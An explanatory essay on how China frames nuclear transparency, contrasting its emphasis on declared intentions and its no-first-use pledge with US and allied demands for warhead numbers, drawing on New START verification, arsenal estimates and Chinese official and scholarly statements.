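# Transparency of intentions and transparency of capabilities in Chinese arms control diplomacy

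## What a state can disclose about its weapons and plans

Nuclear transparency means telling other countries about one's own nuclear weapons. China and the United States disagree about what is most important to disclose. Chinese officials put intentions and policies first, above all China's pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, known as no first use (NFU). American officials and their allies reply that nobody can check such a pledge, and they ask China to disclose its plans and the number and location of its weapons.

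Foreign complaints about China's transparency, and China's replies, have changed little over the years. In October 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, answered American complaints by calling China's strategy and intention "more transparent and predictable", according to *Fu Cong* (2020), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, was asked about American and Japanese claims of a massive and non-transparent build-up. According to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026), Chen replied that China has a strategy of self-defence and a policy of no first use, and keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires, but gave no figures. Whether such a reply counts as transparency depends on what a state can be transparent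 about, and there are at least five candidates.

### Capability, posture, policy, plans and intention

Capability covers the number, types, locations and performance of a state's weapons, and how many more it plans to build. Posture is how the state builds, bases and trains its forces and how ready it keeps them, and outsiders can observe part of it. Declaratory policy is what the government says publicly about when it would use its weapons. Operational plans are the targets and strike options the armed forces have prepared, and governments keep nearly all of this secret. Intention is what the leaders actually mean to do.

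A state can reveal any one of these and hide the rest. Britain is open about an important part of its posture. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a British commitment to keep at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times. But since 2021 the British government has declined to publish how many weapons it holds or how many warheads and missiles it has deployed. The United States has published an exact warhead total, but the public knows its strategic war plan, OPLAN 8010-12, only in outline. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a family of plans against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. China publishes a rule about the use of its nuclear weapons but does not publish how many it has.

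A state's weapons plans can also change while its declaratory policy stays the same, so someone who follows only the policy can miss the change. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, published by the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington research and advocacy group, reports that in August 2026 two US officials argued for more tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for use in a regional war, while stressing that American declaratory policy would not change. The officials were Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, and Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command. They gave little indication of whether the extra weapons were for starting a nuclear exchange or for responding to one. By 25 November, two senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, were calling on the defense secretary to drop the plans, according to *New Pentagon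 Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026).

Policy and intention are the pair people most often confuse, and Chinese documents usually name them together, as "intentions and policies". A policy is a dated, public rule that anyone can quote back to the government that issued it. An intention is a state of mind, and it can change suddenly, with a new leader or a losing war, without anyone amending a document. A leader who has never had to choose between defeat and using a nuclear weapon may not yet have a settled intention, in which case even an honest government has none to disclose.

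Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, treats these layers separately for China. Cheng finds that China still appears to follow NFU in its doctrine and operations, but thinks Chinese leaders would probably consider dropping it if they faced a threat to their existence. Cheng calls President Xi Jinping's reasons for enlarging the arsenal a mystery to Western audiences and perhaps even to Chinese officials. Explanations in the literature include fear of American missile defences, a wish for more freedom of action in a war over Taiwan, and the pursuit of great-power status. The same new missiles would fit any of these explanations, so even a full count of the weapons would not show which is right.

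No government can fully provide "transparency of intentions." A state can publish its declaratory policy, but readers have to infer its intentions from that policy and whatever else they can see.

### Telling, checking and reassuring

Transparency means disclosing information about a state's weapons and plans. Verification means checking, without relying on a state's word, whether it has kept a commitment. Both aim at reassurance, or making a rival feel less threatened, but the rival may not be reassured even when both are done well.

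The fullest recent example of combining disclosure with verification is the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two countries shared a database of the numbers, types and locations of everything the treaty covered, and notified each other of changes. Every missile carried its own identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it.

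Each side checked the other's declarations mainly through satellites and up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten of these were at working missile, submarine or bomber bases. At a missile or submarine base, the inspectors could pick one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the protective shells that each carry a single warhead back through the atmosphere. The hosts could cover the shells to protect design secrets as long as the number stayed evident. The inspectors then compared their count with the number the host had declared for that missile. A country that cheated on many missiles could not know which one the inspectors would choose. According to a 2012 State Department paper, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, the data exchanges gave a detailed picture of each side's forces, and the inspections let the other side confirm it.

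China has never published figures like those the United States and Russia exchanged under New START. The early 2022 exchange listed 1,515 U.S. warheads on 686 missiles and bombers and 1,474 Russian warheads on 526, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. These figures were incomplete because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, and did not track warheads in storage.

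Most of the disclosure under New START has now ended. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The State Department (2025) reported that Russia had refused since 2022 to allow inspections, as the treaty required, and that it also stopped sending data and notifications after announcing a suspension of the treaty in February 2023. The United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and missile-test recordings, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The last American figures under the treaty, for 1 March 2023, were 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. Before the suspension, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

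A statement about capabilities is not checkable just because it contains a number. Russia continued to say that it respected the treaty's central limits, but from 2023 on the United States had satellites to check that assurance and no data or inspectors. That is fairly close to its position with China's assurance about use.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits informally for another year, and President Donald Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). The next day, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their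 joint statement laid out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found no negotiations under way in any format.

Outside the treaty, Washington has at times published the size of its whole stockpile. The last such figure, in the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), was 3,748 warheads in September 2023, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The release gives a total for every year from 1962 and reports that the 2023 total excludes about 2,000 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

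No treaty allowed Russian or Chinese inspectors to check the American figure by counting the reserve. There is still good reason to believe it. Before the release, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, had used budget papers and other public sources to estimate 3,708 warheads, which differed from the official figure by only 40. Such an independent estimate is a weak form of verification, and it works for the United States because so many other American government documents are public.

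A government can stop this kind of disclosure whenever it wants. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running FAS tally (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025), reports that the United States released yearly totals up to 2018, then refused to disclose them, released them in 2021, refused for two more years, and released them again in 2024. France announced in early 2026 that it too would stop publishing its figures. The Western nuclear powers have been moving toward China's practice of not publishing numbers.

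Reassurance needs separate treatment because no amount of disclosure guarantees it. A Russian officer who had counted the warheads on an American missile would know more about what could hit Russia, but might not feel any safer. In Shenzhen the three presidents tried to reassure without disclosing anything when they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

### A rule without exceptions and a rule with many

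China announced its no-first-use (NFU) pledge on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, and has attached no conditions to it. The version in its November 2025 white paper, which Cheng quotes, applies "at any time and under any circumstances". China also promises never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. On the face of it, a Chinese leader could not order a nuclear strike in reply to a conventional invasion, a chemical attack or the sinking of the whole Chinese navy.

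The United States has no such rule. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the last full public statement of American nuclear policy, the Biden administration kept the option of using nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances" to defend the vital interests of the country, its allies and its partners. It rejected both NFU and a "sole purpose" declaration, under which the weapons would exist only to deter or answer nuclear attack, though it kept sole purpose as a goal. The first Trump administration had said in 2018 that extreme circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that Colby told senators in March 2026 that there would be no new formal review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good".

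The Chinese text states a much clearer rule than the American one. Readers cannot tell from the American wording whether a particular cyberattack or naval defeat would count as extreme, and this vagueness is useful to a government that wants to deter more than nuclear attack. But even a clear text cannot show how closely a government would follow it at the worst point in a war, because that depends on the government's intentions.

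### Why a state wants to be able to strike second

Much of the later argument depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 warheads. An attacker expects to destroy 90 percent of them in a surprise strike and to stop half of the remaining 20 with missile defences, so ten would get through. If the attacker considers the loss of ten cities unbearable, it will not attack. But if better intelligence and more accurate missiles raise the share destroyed to 99 percent, two warheads would survive and one would get through. In a severe enough crisis, the attacker might accept that risk.

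The threatened country can try to restore the old position just by building more warheads, but at a 99 percent loss rate it would need 2,000 for ten to get through. Hiding the weapons, moving them around or sending them to sea is usually cheaper. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the wish for a secure second strike, as rivals improve their missiles and defences, is perhaps the most important motive for modernisation in all nine nuclear-armed states.

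Capability transparency is riskier for states with small arsenals. A list of weapon locations is far more useful to an attacker who has 200 targets to find than to one who faces thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines at sea.

### How many warheads, and how outsiders know

The FAS estimates of the three largest arsenals in 2026, by Kristensen and colleagues, are as follows. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles and those at bases with operational forces, and the stockpile is all warheads the military holds for possible use.

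| | Deployed | In storage | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |

SIPRI's yearbook also puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead both counts. In March 2026, Correll gave Congress a higher figure for Russia, about 4,600. The difference of 200 warheads between the two figures for Russia equals almost a third of China's stockpile.

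Beijing has never published a total for its nuclear warheads. Fu came close to implying one in 2020, when he said that the American arsenal, which he put at about 6,000 warheads, was about 20 times the size of China's. That would give China about 300, though he may have borrowed an outside estimate. By the FAS totals, the American arsenal is now about eight times as large as China's.

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of Chinese warheads without Beijing's help, starting from the missiles, submarines and bombers. Military parades show which types exist. Commercial satellite images show bases, and because the Chinese armed forces build to standard layouts, understanding one base helps analysts interpret others. The paper then assigns a likely number of warheads to each kind of launcher and adds them up.

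China's stock of nuclear material limits how many warheads it can build. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of separated plutonium for weapons. That is potentially enough for about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but China would need to produce more material for a much larger force. The limit has become harder to estimate because China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

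The method's weakness is that the forces analysts can see do not account for the total they publish. The Pentagon has put the stockpile in the low 600s. Kristensen and colleagues cannot reproduce that from observable forces unless they assign up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, so they assume China has made many warheads for missiles it is still fielding. They also warn that American statements about Chinese forces rarely come with evidence and can lean toward the worst case. The figure of 620 therefore depends partly on counting and partly on trust in the Pentagon.

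Pentagon estimates of China's arsenal seem to have erred in both directions, so there is no simple way to correct them. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, which proved far too high. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. More recent estimates seem to have been too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the department has a bad record on the growth of the Chinese force, and cites General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". The Pentagon now expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it also reported slower production in 2024. Chinese officials call such reports exaggerated but have not given a number of their own.

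## How Beijing has stated its position since 1991

China has had an official position on military transparency since 1991, when it submitted a working paper, "China's Basic Position on Objective Information on Military Matters", to the United Nations Disarmament Commission. The Chinese nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang summarises the paper in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie Endowment collection. China argued that the purpose of transparency is to make the world more secure, so no state should have to weaken its own security to provide it. It also argued that governments should work out the specific measures together, as equals, and take part voluntarily.

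That argument does not favour transparency about intentions over transparency about numbers. The preference came later, and by 2025 it was central to Beijing's official position.

### When China wanted the superpowers to publish first

In March 1993 China's disarmament ambassador, Hou Zhitong, sent a fuller statement, *Position of the Chinese Delegation on Transparency in Armaments* (1993), to the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating forum in Geneva. Its eight points include the principles that every country may keep the arms it needs for legitimate self-defence and that no transparency measure should weaken that defence. The delegation also wanted governments to agree on measures jointly and change them as conditions changed. Because countries face different threats, it thought it unwise to insist on uniform rules and wanted each country to choose the measures that suited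 it. A month later Peng Qingyuan, a member of the standing committee of China's legislature, presented eight very similar principles to a conference of parliamentarians in New Delhi.

The 1993 document contains neither the word "intentions" nor the no-first-use pledge. The delegation mostly used "transparency" to mean information about weapons. It argued that openness helps countries "decide upon appropriate levels of armament", which makes sense only if they learn what weapons others have. It also wanted the countries with the largest arsenals to take the lead in "making public information on their arsenals and the deployment of their forces", while cutting those forces drastically. Washington now wants the same kind of information from China, including the numbers and locations of its weapons.

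The delegation expected these cuts and disclosures to create favourable conditions for transparency everywhere. Chinese diplomats still insist that the largest nuclear powers must disarm first, but the transparency passages in the 2025 and 2026 documents no longer call on those powers to publish first. Repeating that demand would be awkward now, because the United States has at times published its totals and has cut its stockpile deeply. Others could ask when China's turn comes, although China could answer that the American arsenal is still far larger.

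### How intentions moved to the top

Chinese specialists gave priority to transparency of intentions before the government did. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003) describes a project that brought Chinese and Western arms control experts together. The Chinese participants cared most about "the transparency of intentions", meaning statements that clarify a government's position on important security questions. The Western participants wanted modest technical measures for specific problems, and one of them felt the two sides were "talking past each other".

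The Chinese delegation in Geneva had not taken up the idea by 2008 and 2009, when it proposed four principles on transparency in armaments. According to Wu, these mostly repeated Peng's. The delegation also said that transparency is only one kind of confidence-building measure and does not necessarily bring security.

The earliest official statement in Wu's history to rank one form of transparency above others came from Major General Qian Lihua, who ran the defence ministry's foreign affairs office. On 23 October 2009 he told an interviewer that transparency about strategic intent is the most important form, and that China's was very high. He added that military transparency depends on mutual trust, and that the United States had damaged that trust by selling weapons to Taiwan and sending reconnaissance aircraft and ships into China's coastal waters. In 1993 the Chinese delegation had said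 the reverse, that transparency helps to create trust.

China's national report to the 2010 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) did not include Qian's ranking in its passage on transparency. In that passage, which Wu quotes, the government called its nuclear policy "consistent, open and transparent" and repeated the principles of voluntary action and undiminished security for all. A foreign ministry working paper for the same conference, *Nuclear disarmament and reduction of the danger of nuclear war* (2010), also has no ranking. It calls on states to pledge no first use (NFU) as a step toward disarmament and a lower danger of nuclear war, and covers transparency measures in a different paragraph. In these 2010 papers, then, Chinese diplomats presented NFU as a restraint on the use of nuclear weapons and did not yet call it a form of transparency.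 Wu found the 2015 national report basically consistent with the 2010 one.

Both ideas became standard sometime in the next ten years. The Hiroshima Report for 2021, a scorecard on the website Hiroshima for Peace, noted that China argued that transparency of intentions was important while being the least transparent of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states about its capabilities. By November 2025, the ranking of intentions above capabilities was in a government white paper. China's arsenal had grown in the meantime, and so had foreign criticism. The timing suggests that China developed the ranking in response to critics, which fits Wu's complaint that its transparency policy has stayed in "a state of passive response". It does not prove that the ranking is insincere, since Chinese specialists were already arguing for it in 2003, when the arsenal was small.

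### What China claims now

The State Council Information Office devotes a few lines of its 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, to nuclear transparency. It argues that states should practise transparency voluntarily, each in a way that suits its own circumstances, and that openness about "intentions and policies" is the most useful kind for now. It then restates China's commitment to peaceful development, its nuclear strategy of self-defence and its no-first-use policy, and calls this "the most practical measure of transparency".

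The foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the national report that China submitted to the NPT review conference in April 2026, omits the earlier sentence ranking intentions and policies first. Paragraph 26 still describes no first use as the most practical measure of transparency, but adds a warning that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability".

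Ambassador Li Chijiang repeated the ranking on 16 October 2026, when he answered critics of China's nuclear policy in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* ("Chinese disarmament ambassador opposes some countries' distortion and smearing of China's nuclear policy", 2026) reports that his rebuttal used the white paper's formula almost word for word. Li also said that the NFU policy had not changed and would not change. Xinhua's account of his main speech that day, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), mentions the consistency of NFU but not transparency.

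These texts combine four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

Li ranked transparency of intentions and policies above other kinds of disclosure, describing it as 最有现实意义, roughly "has the most practical significance". The ranking concerns usefulness, and it does not imply that warhead numbers are useless or that a government that has stated its policy has nothing more to disclose.

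China's preference for disclosing intentions over capabilities holds "given the current international security situation". Its no-first-use pledge, by contrast, applies at any time and under any circumstances, so on paper only the preference could lapse. The Chinese delegation made a similar point in 1993, when it said that transparency depends on international conditions. Chinese officials have been fairly clear about what they dislike in the present situation. The white paper criticises a "certain country", plainly the United States, for seeking absolute strategic superiority and placing intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific. It also objects to the rapid advance of missile defence. But neither the white paper nor the NPT report sets out criteria for when the situation would be good enough for China to publish numbers. The foreign ministry is just as vague about disarmament talks,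 saying that all nuclear-weapon states should join them "when conditions are ripe".

A no-first-use (NFU) pledge is a promise of restraint, and announcing it reveals one rule about when China would use its weapons. The foreign ministry goes further and treats NFU as transparency in itself, writing in paragraph 26 that renouncing first use would "embody the true value of transparency". By that standard, a country with an NFU policy and a secret arsenal can be more transparent than one that publishes its warhead total but keeps the option of striking first. Wu accepts a narrower claim, that China is the most transparent country in the world about the conditions under which it would use nuclear weapons. That is a fair description of China's declaratory policy.

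China holds that each state has the right to decide what to disclose, and Li said that no single template applies to all states. This is the oldest part of China's position, and it lets China keep its warhead total secret. Someone could agree with Beijing that intentions matter most and still ask how many warheads China has. China answers that disclosure is voluntary, and that disclosing some states' sensitive information could harm nuclear security. Chinese scholars have given a fuller reason for secrecy, arguing that a weaker state needs it to protect its weapons.

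China is less willing to let other countries decide how transparent to be. The foreign ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), which lists what China wanted the NPT conference to adopt, proposes that nuclear-weapon states explore "equal nuclear transparency measures on a voluntary basis". The ministry does not define "equal", which could mean the same disclosures from everyone or the same loss of security. The paper also calls on non-nuclear states that take part in nuclear sharing, such as NATO members that host American bombs, to accept "corresponding nuclear transparency responsibilities". In a separate statement on NPT reporting, the ministry argued that any review of the nuclear powers' national reports should extend to states under a "nuclear umbrella", which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. It said these states influence where their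 protectors deploy nuclear weapons and when they would use them.

### What China counts as disclosure

The foreign ministry says China practises "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security", and its 2026 report lists examples. The table separates what each example revealed about policy or intention from what it revealed about weapons.

| Disclosure | Policy or intention | Capability |
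|---|---|---|
| White papers: four on arms control and non-proliferation since 1995, ten on defence from 1998 to 2019 | NFU, the self-defence strategy, promises to non-nuclear states | Areas of improvement in the latest one, such as early warning and missile penetration, without quantities |
| National reports to NPT meetings | The same policies | Names of missile types in 2026, without quantities |
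| Joint statements on not targeting other nuclear powers, 1994 to 2022 | China does not aim its nuclear weapons at them | None |
| Advance notice of a missile launch, September 2024 | The launch was not an attack | China was about to fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific |
| Military parade, September 2025 | An official message that the forces are defensive | Five named missiles for launch from land, sea and air |
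| Diplomats' visit to the 816 nuclear facility, March 2026 | China once stopped a large nuclear project | Nothing about current forces |

The parade revealed the most about weapons. China showed its land-, sea- and air-based nuclear forces together for the first time, including the long-range, air-launched JingLei-1, the submarine-launched JuLang-3 and the land-based DongFeng-61. Chinese parades have become more informative over the decades. The country's strategic missiles first appeared in public at the 1984 parade, and according to Wu, television commentators identified only the kinds of weapon in 1984 and 1999 but gave the missiles' names in 2009 and 2015. In 2026 the foreign ministry itself listed the names in a report to an international conference. China has thus become somewhat more transparent about its capabilities, even as its official texts have come to rank such transparency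 lower. But the parades still do not show how many of each missile China has or how many warheads each one carries.

The 816 facility in Chongqing was 85 percent complete when China suspended construction, and it is now decommissioned. Representatives of nearly 20 countries visited it during an arms control seminar. The ministry presents the unfinished plant as proof of China's determination to restrain its nuclear forces. The plant is stronger evidence than a statement that China once gave up a costly project, but visitors learn nothing there about the plants that supply the present build-up. China has opened working military sites in the past. Wu reports that between 2005 and 2011 it took several senior American officials, including two defense secretaries, to the headquarters of the corps that operated its land-based nuclear missiles. The 2026 list contains no comparable recent visit.

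Some Chinese experts would sort the list differently. In *履约报告展现核领域中国担当*, a commentary on the NPT report, Guo Xiaobing groups the white papers, the advance notices, the opening of the retired facility and talks among the five nuclear-weapon states, and says China uses transparency of intentions to prevent strategic misjudgement. On that reading, notifying other countries of a launch counts as transparency of intentions because it shows goodwill. It is also one of the more useful items for a rival, whose radar operators might otherwise have to guess why an intercontinental missile is in the air. China and Russia signed a launch notification agreement in 2009 and extended it in 2020 for ten years. The NPT report lists no equivalent agreement with the United States.

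The State Council Information Office counted two arms control white papers since 1995, whereas the foreign ministry counted four, apparently because it added the 2025 paper and an earlier one on non-proliferation. According to Li Meng's *Global Times* article *中国提交履行《不扩散核武器条约》情况报告*, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the 2026 NPT report China's latest voluntary transparency measure. Yet the ministry writes in the report's first paragraph that a 2010 action plan required it. States must report, but each decides how much to include. More importantly, China has not published a defence white paper since 2019, a period in which outside estimates of its arsenal have roughly tripled.

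The list also leaves out much of what foreigners have learned. In December 2010 a local news outlet in Guangdong province reported that officials had welcomed a newly arrived army unit, number 96166. Outside observers already knew that the unit was a missile brigade, so the report revealed its new location. In 2014 military enthusiasts found a mention of the DF-41 missile in a progress report on the website of a provincial environmental monitoring centre, which soon went offline. No Chinese institution was previously known to have acknowledged the missile. Wu, who collected these cases, thinks informal disclosure spares the military a complicated declassification process and some diplomatic trouble, but does not improve China's reputation for openness.

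### What is missing

The white paper and the 2026 NPT report do not give the number of China's warheads, the size of its military stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium, or the planned size of the force. China has placed 30 nuclear facilities under international safeguards, including reactors and a uranium enrichment plant, but that does not reveal how much material the weapons programme holds. According to Wu, the government gives priority to releasing information about its intentions, followed by the history of the programme and then existing forces, while future plans "barely come up at all". Wu adds that some foreign scholars have concluded from China's reticence that it may have far more weapons than most people think, and have therefore opposed cuts to their own countries' arsenals.

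Neither document explains why the arsenal is growing. This fourth omission is harder to defend on China's own terms, because a government's reason for building weapons is part of its intentions, which China says matter most.

According to the State Council Information Office, China is improving early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability so that its weapons are reliable and can deter nuclear attack. This purpose could justify better missiles for a force of 200 warheads or 2,000. Officials also say that China keeps its forces at the minimum level that national security requires. Wu looked for the criteria behind that minimum and found that Chinese experts, when asked, usually repeat the phrase. The foreign ministry's 2026 report offers one clue when it says that China has "continuously assessed challenges in the external security environment".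 The minimum can therefore rise with the threat, but foreign readers cannot work out by how much.

Outside analysts agree that the white paper is vague but disagree about how much that matters. *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?*, published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, takes the harsher view. It criticises China for refusing even to acknowledge that its forces are growing, and argues that other countries must guess why and where the growth will end. China would need about 5,000 warheads if it wanted rough parity with the United States, and the article finds a possible hint of that aim in a line about the global balance of power moving "towards greater equilibrium". This is thin evidence, because the line is about world politics in general.

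The Strategist also doubts that American missile defence explains the build-up. Trump announced the Golden Dome, a plan for a missile shield covering the whole United States, in January 2025, several years after the Chinese expansion began. This timing rules out Golden Dome as the original cause, but not American missile defence more generally. China had already objected to global missile defence in its 2010 working paper, and the Union of Concerned Scientists noted in 2003 that American plans had left China unsure how large an arsenal it would need.

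Robert Rust, a China analyst at the same organisation, was less disappointed. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025), Rust thinks China tacitly acknowledges a significant expansion and presents it as a way to strengthen a defensive posture. Rust agrees that Beijing rejects calls to reveal capabilities and locations. But secrecy protects the second strike on which that posture rests, so Rust argues that a sudden end to it would not necessarily be good news, because it could mean China was moving away from that posture.

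Rust also thinks China's position could change somewhat, and cites a 2025 article in which Wu argued that China may soon be confident enough in its arsenal's survival to discuss measures for reducing nuclear risks. China has tended to regard such measures as a threat to its ability to retaliate. If Wu is right, the build-up that foreign governments complain about could make China more willing to talk. The white paper does not commit China to publishing more once it has that confidence.

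## The Chinese case for putting intentions before numbers

Chinese officials usually state their preference for transparency of intentions without defending it at length. Chinese scholars have supplied the reasons, and Wu's chapter in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, written soon after the military parade of 2015, sets most of them out. Their case has four premises:

1. Weapons threaten a country only if their owner is hostile.
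2. A clear rule about when a state will use its weapons tells others more than a count of them.
3. Governments should settle the large political questions before the technical ones.
4. A state with a small force would endanger it by revealing how many weapons it has and where they are.

The danger to a small force is the only real argument for secrecy among them, and it gets weaker as the force grows.

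### Weapons and hostility

Wu illustrates the first premise with the United States, which worries about North Korean nuclear weapons but not British ones. Britain could do far more damage to American cities, so the worry must depend on more than the damage the weapons could do. Wu argues that when two countries feel no hostility, it does not matter whether one is open with the other about its weapons.

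This shows that intentions matter a great deal, but not that declarations reveal them. Americans know Britain is friendly from decades of alliance, shared intelligence and the American-made missiles on British submarines, not from a British statement of nuclear policy. Washington trusts Britain even though Britain has no NFU policy, is deliberately vague about when it would use its weapons, and has a less clear declaratory policy than China.

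Hostility between rivals also makes information about their weapons more valuable. Wu's own study of US–Soviet arms control, *大国竞争中的军备控制与全球战略稳定* ("Arms control and global strategic stability in great-power competition"), describes one example, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In 1960 an American intelligence assessment expected the Soviet Union to deploy 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles in 1961. Reconnaissance satellites then showed that it had 10 to 25.

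Wu also describes the Tallinn air defence system, which the Soviet Union began building near Leningrad in the 1960s. American analysts could not tell whether it might stop missiles as well as aircraft. The United States therefore developed missiles that carried several warheads each, and assigned more than 100 extra warheads to Tallinn and to Moscow's missile defences. It later established that Tallinn could not stop missiles, but by then the American military did not want to give up the new technology. Americans assumed the worst about weapons they could not see because they assumed the worst about the Soviet Union. The first premise is therefore sound, but between China and the United States it supports more disclosure.

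Chinese scholars reply that disclosure would not calm a government that has already made up its mind. Wu cites Chen Zhou, who edited a Chinese book on military transparency and predicted that Western countries would keep accusing and pressing China even if it became more open. Wu also cites Guo Rui, who studied Western news coverage and found that major outlets did not give China more credit as its defence transparency improved. The credit depended more on how friendly their home countries were with China. Some Chinese writers also felt singled out. *Transparency Conceals Fear* (2010), a commentary translated by Watching America, counted 17 uses of "transparency" in that year's American Nuclear Posture Review, often in connection with China.

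Guo's finding is about journalists, and defence ministries have better information. But Gregory Kulacki, an American analyst who wrote the next chapter of the Carnegie collection, thinks Washington does neglect Chinese intentions. On the day of China's first nuclear test in 1964, President Lyndon Johnson promised to monitor the Chinese programme, stay ahead of it and keep defending Asian allies. A government can keep all three promises without understanding why China wants nuclear weapons. Kulacki adds that American planners give threatening Chinese statements more weight than reassuring ones, which is a reason to doubt that another Chinese declaration would help. A published number might help slightly more, because it would at least put a limit on the worst case.

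### A rule of use and a count

Fu Cong defended the second premise in an October 2020 interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant. He divided nuclear transparency into transparency in doctrine and in numbers, and called China the most transparent nuclear-weapon state on doctrine because its no-first-use pledge is unconditional (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant*, 2020).

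A neighbour can learn things from a no-first-use rule that it cannot learn from a warhead count. A total of 300 or 600 warheads indicates how much damage China could do, but not whether a clash at sea could end in a nuclear strike. In *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, the Chinese arms control specialist Li Bin (2015) explains why such a rule matters even in a conventional war. He imagines a country that attacks with conventional forces and then relies on its nuclear weapons to discourage a conventional counterattack. Someone who saw only the second step would call it deterrence, although the weapons would be protecting an aggressor. A state that will use nuclear weapons only in reply to nuclear weapons cannot make that threat. For a country that has a border dispute with China, a believable no-first-use promise is probably more useful than an exact warhead count.

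Defence ministries still need to know both China's intentions and its capabilities, because its arsenal has grown to an estimated 620 warheads while its no-first-use pledge has not changed. A count can also be more reassuring than a statement of intentions. In the 1980s China mastered the neutron bomb, a battlefield weapon that kills mainly by radiation. According to Wu, foreigners who asked about its purpose got no clear answer because China had not decided whether to deploy it. China never deployed the weapon. An honest list of deployed weapons would have shown no neutron bombs, even while Chinese officials had no settled intention to disclose.

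Fu's interview tests how much listeners can learn from a statement of intention. He said China had the money and the technology to expand its nuclear forces, but added, "It is our strategic choice not to pursue that path." The following summer, outside observers discovered large numbers of new missile silos in China. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, counts 320 in three fields and cites estimates that the stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. Fu may not have known what the armed forces were planning, in which case the foreign ministry could not have disclosed China's intentions. Or he may have thought the expansion still fell within the minimum that China's security requires, in which case listeners could learn very little from his statement.

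An earlier forecast holds up better because it named a condition that readers could watch for. Fan Jishe (2013), then at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also wrote in *China's Nuclear Policy* that China would not repeat the superpowers' mistake of an arms race. But Fan warned that missile defence might change China's nuclear posture, because it could neutralise a small deterrent.

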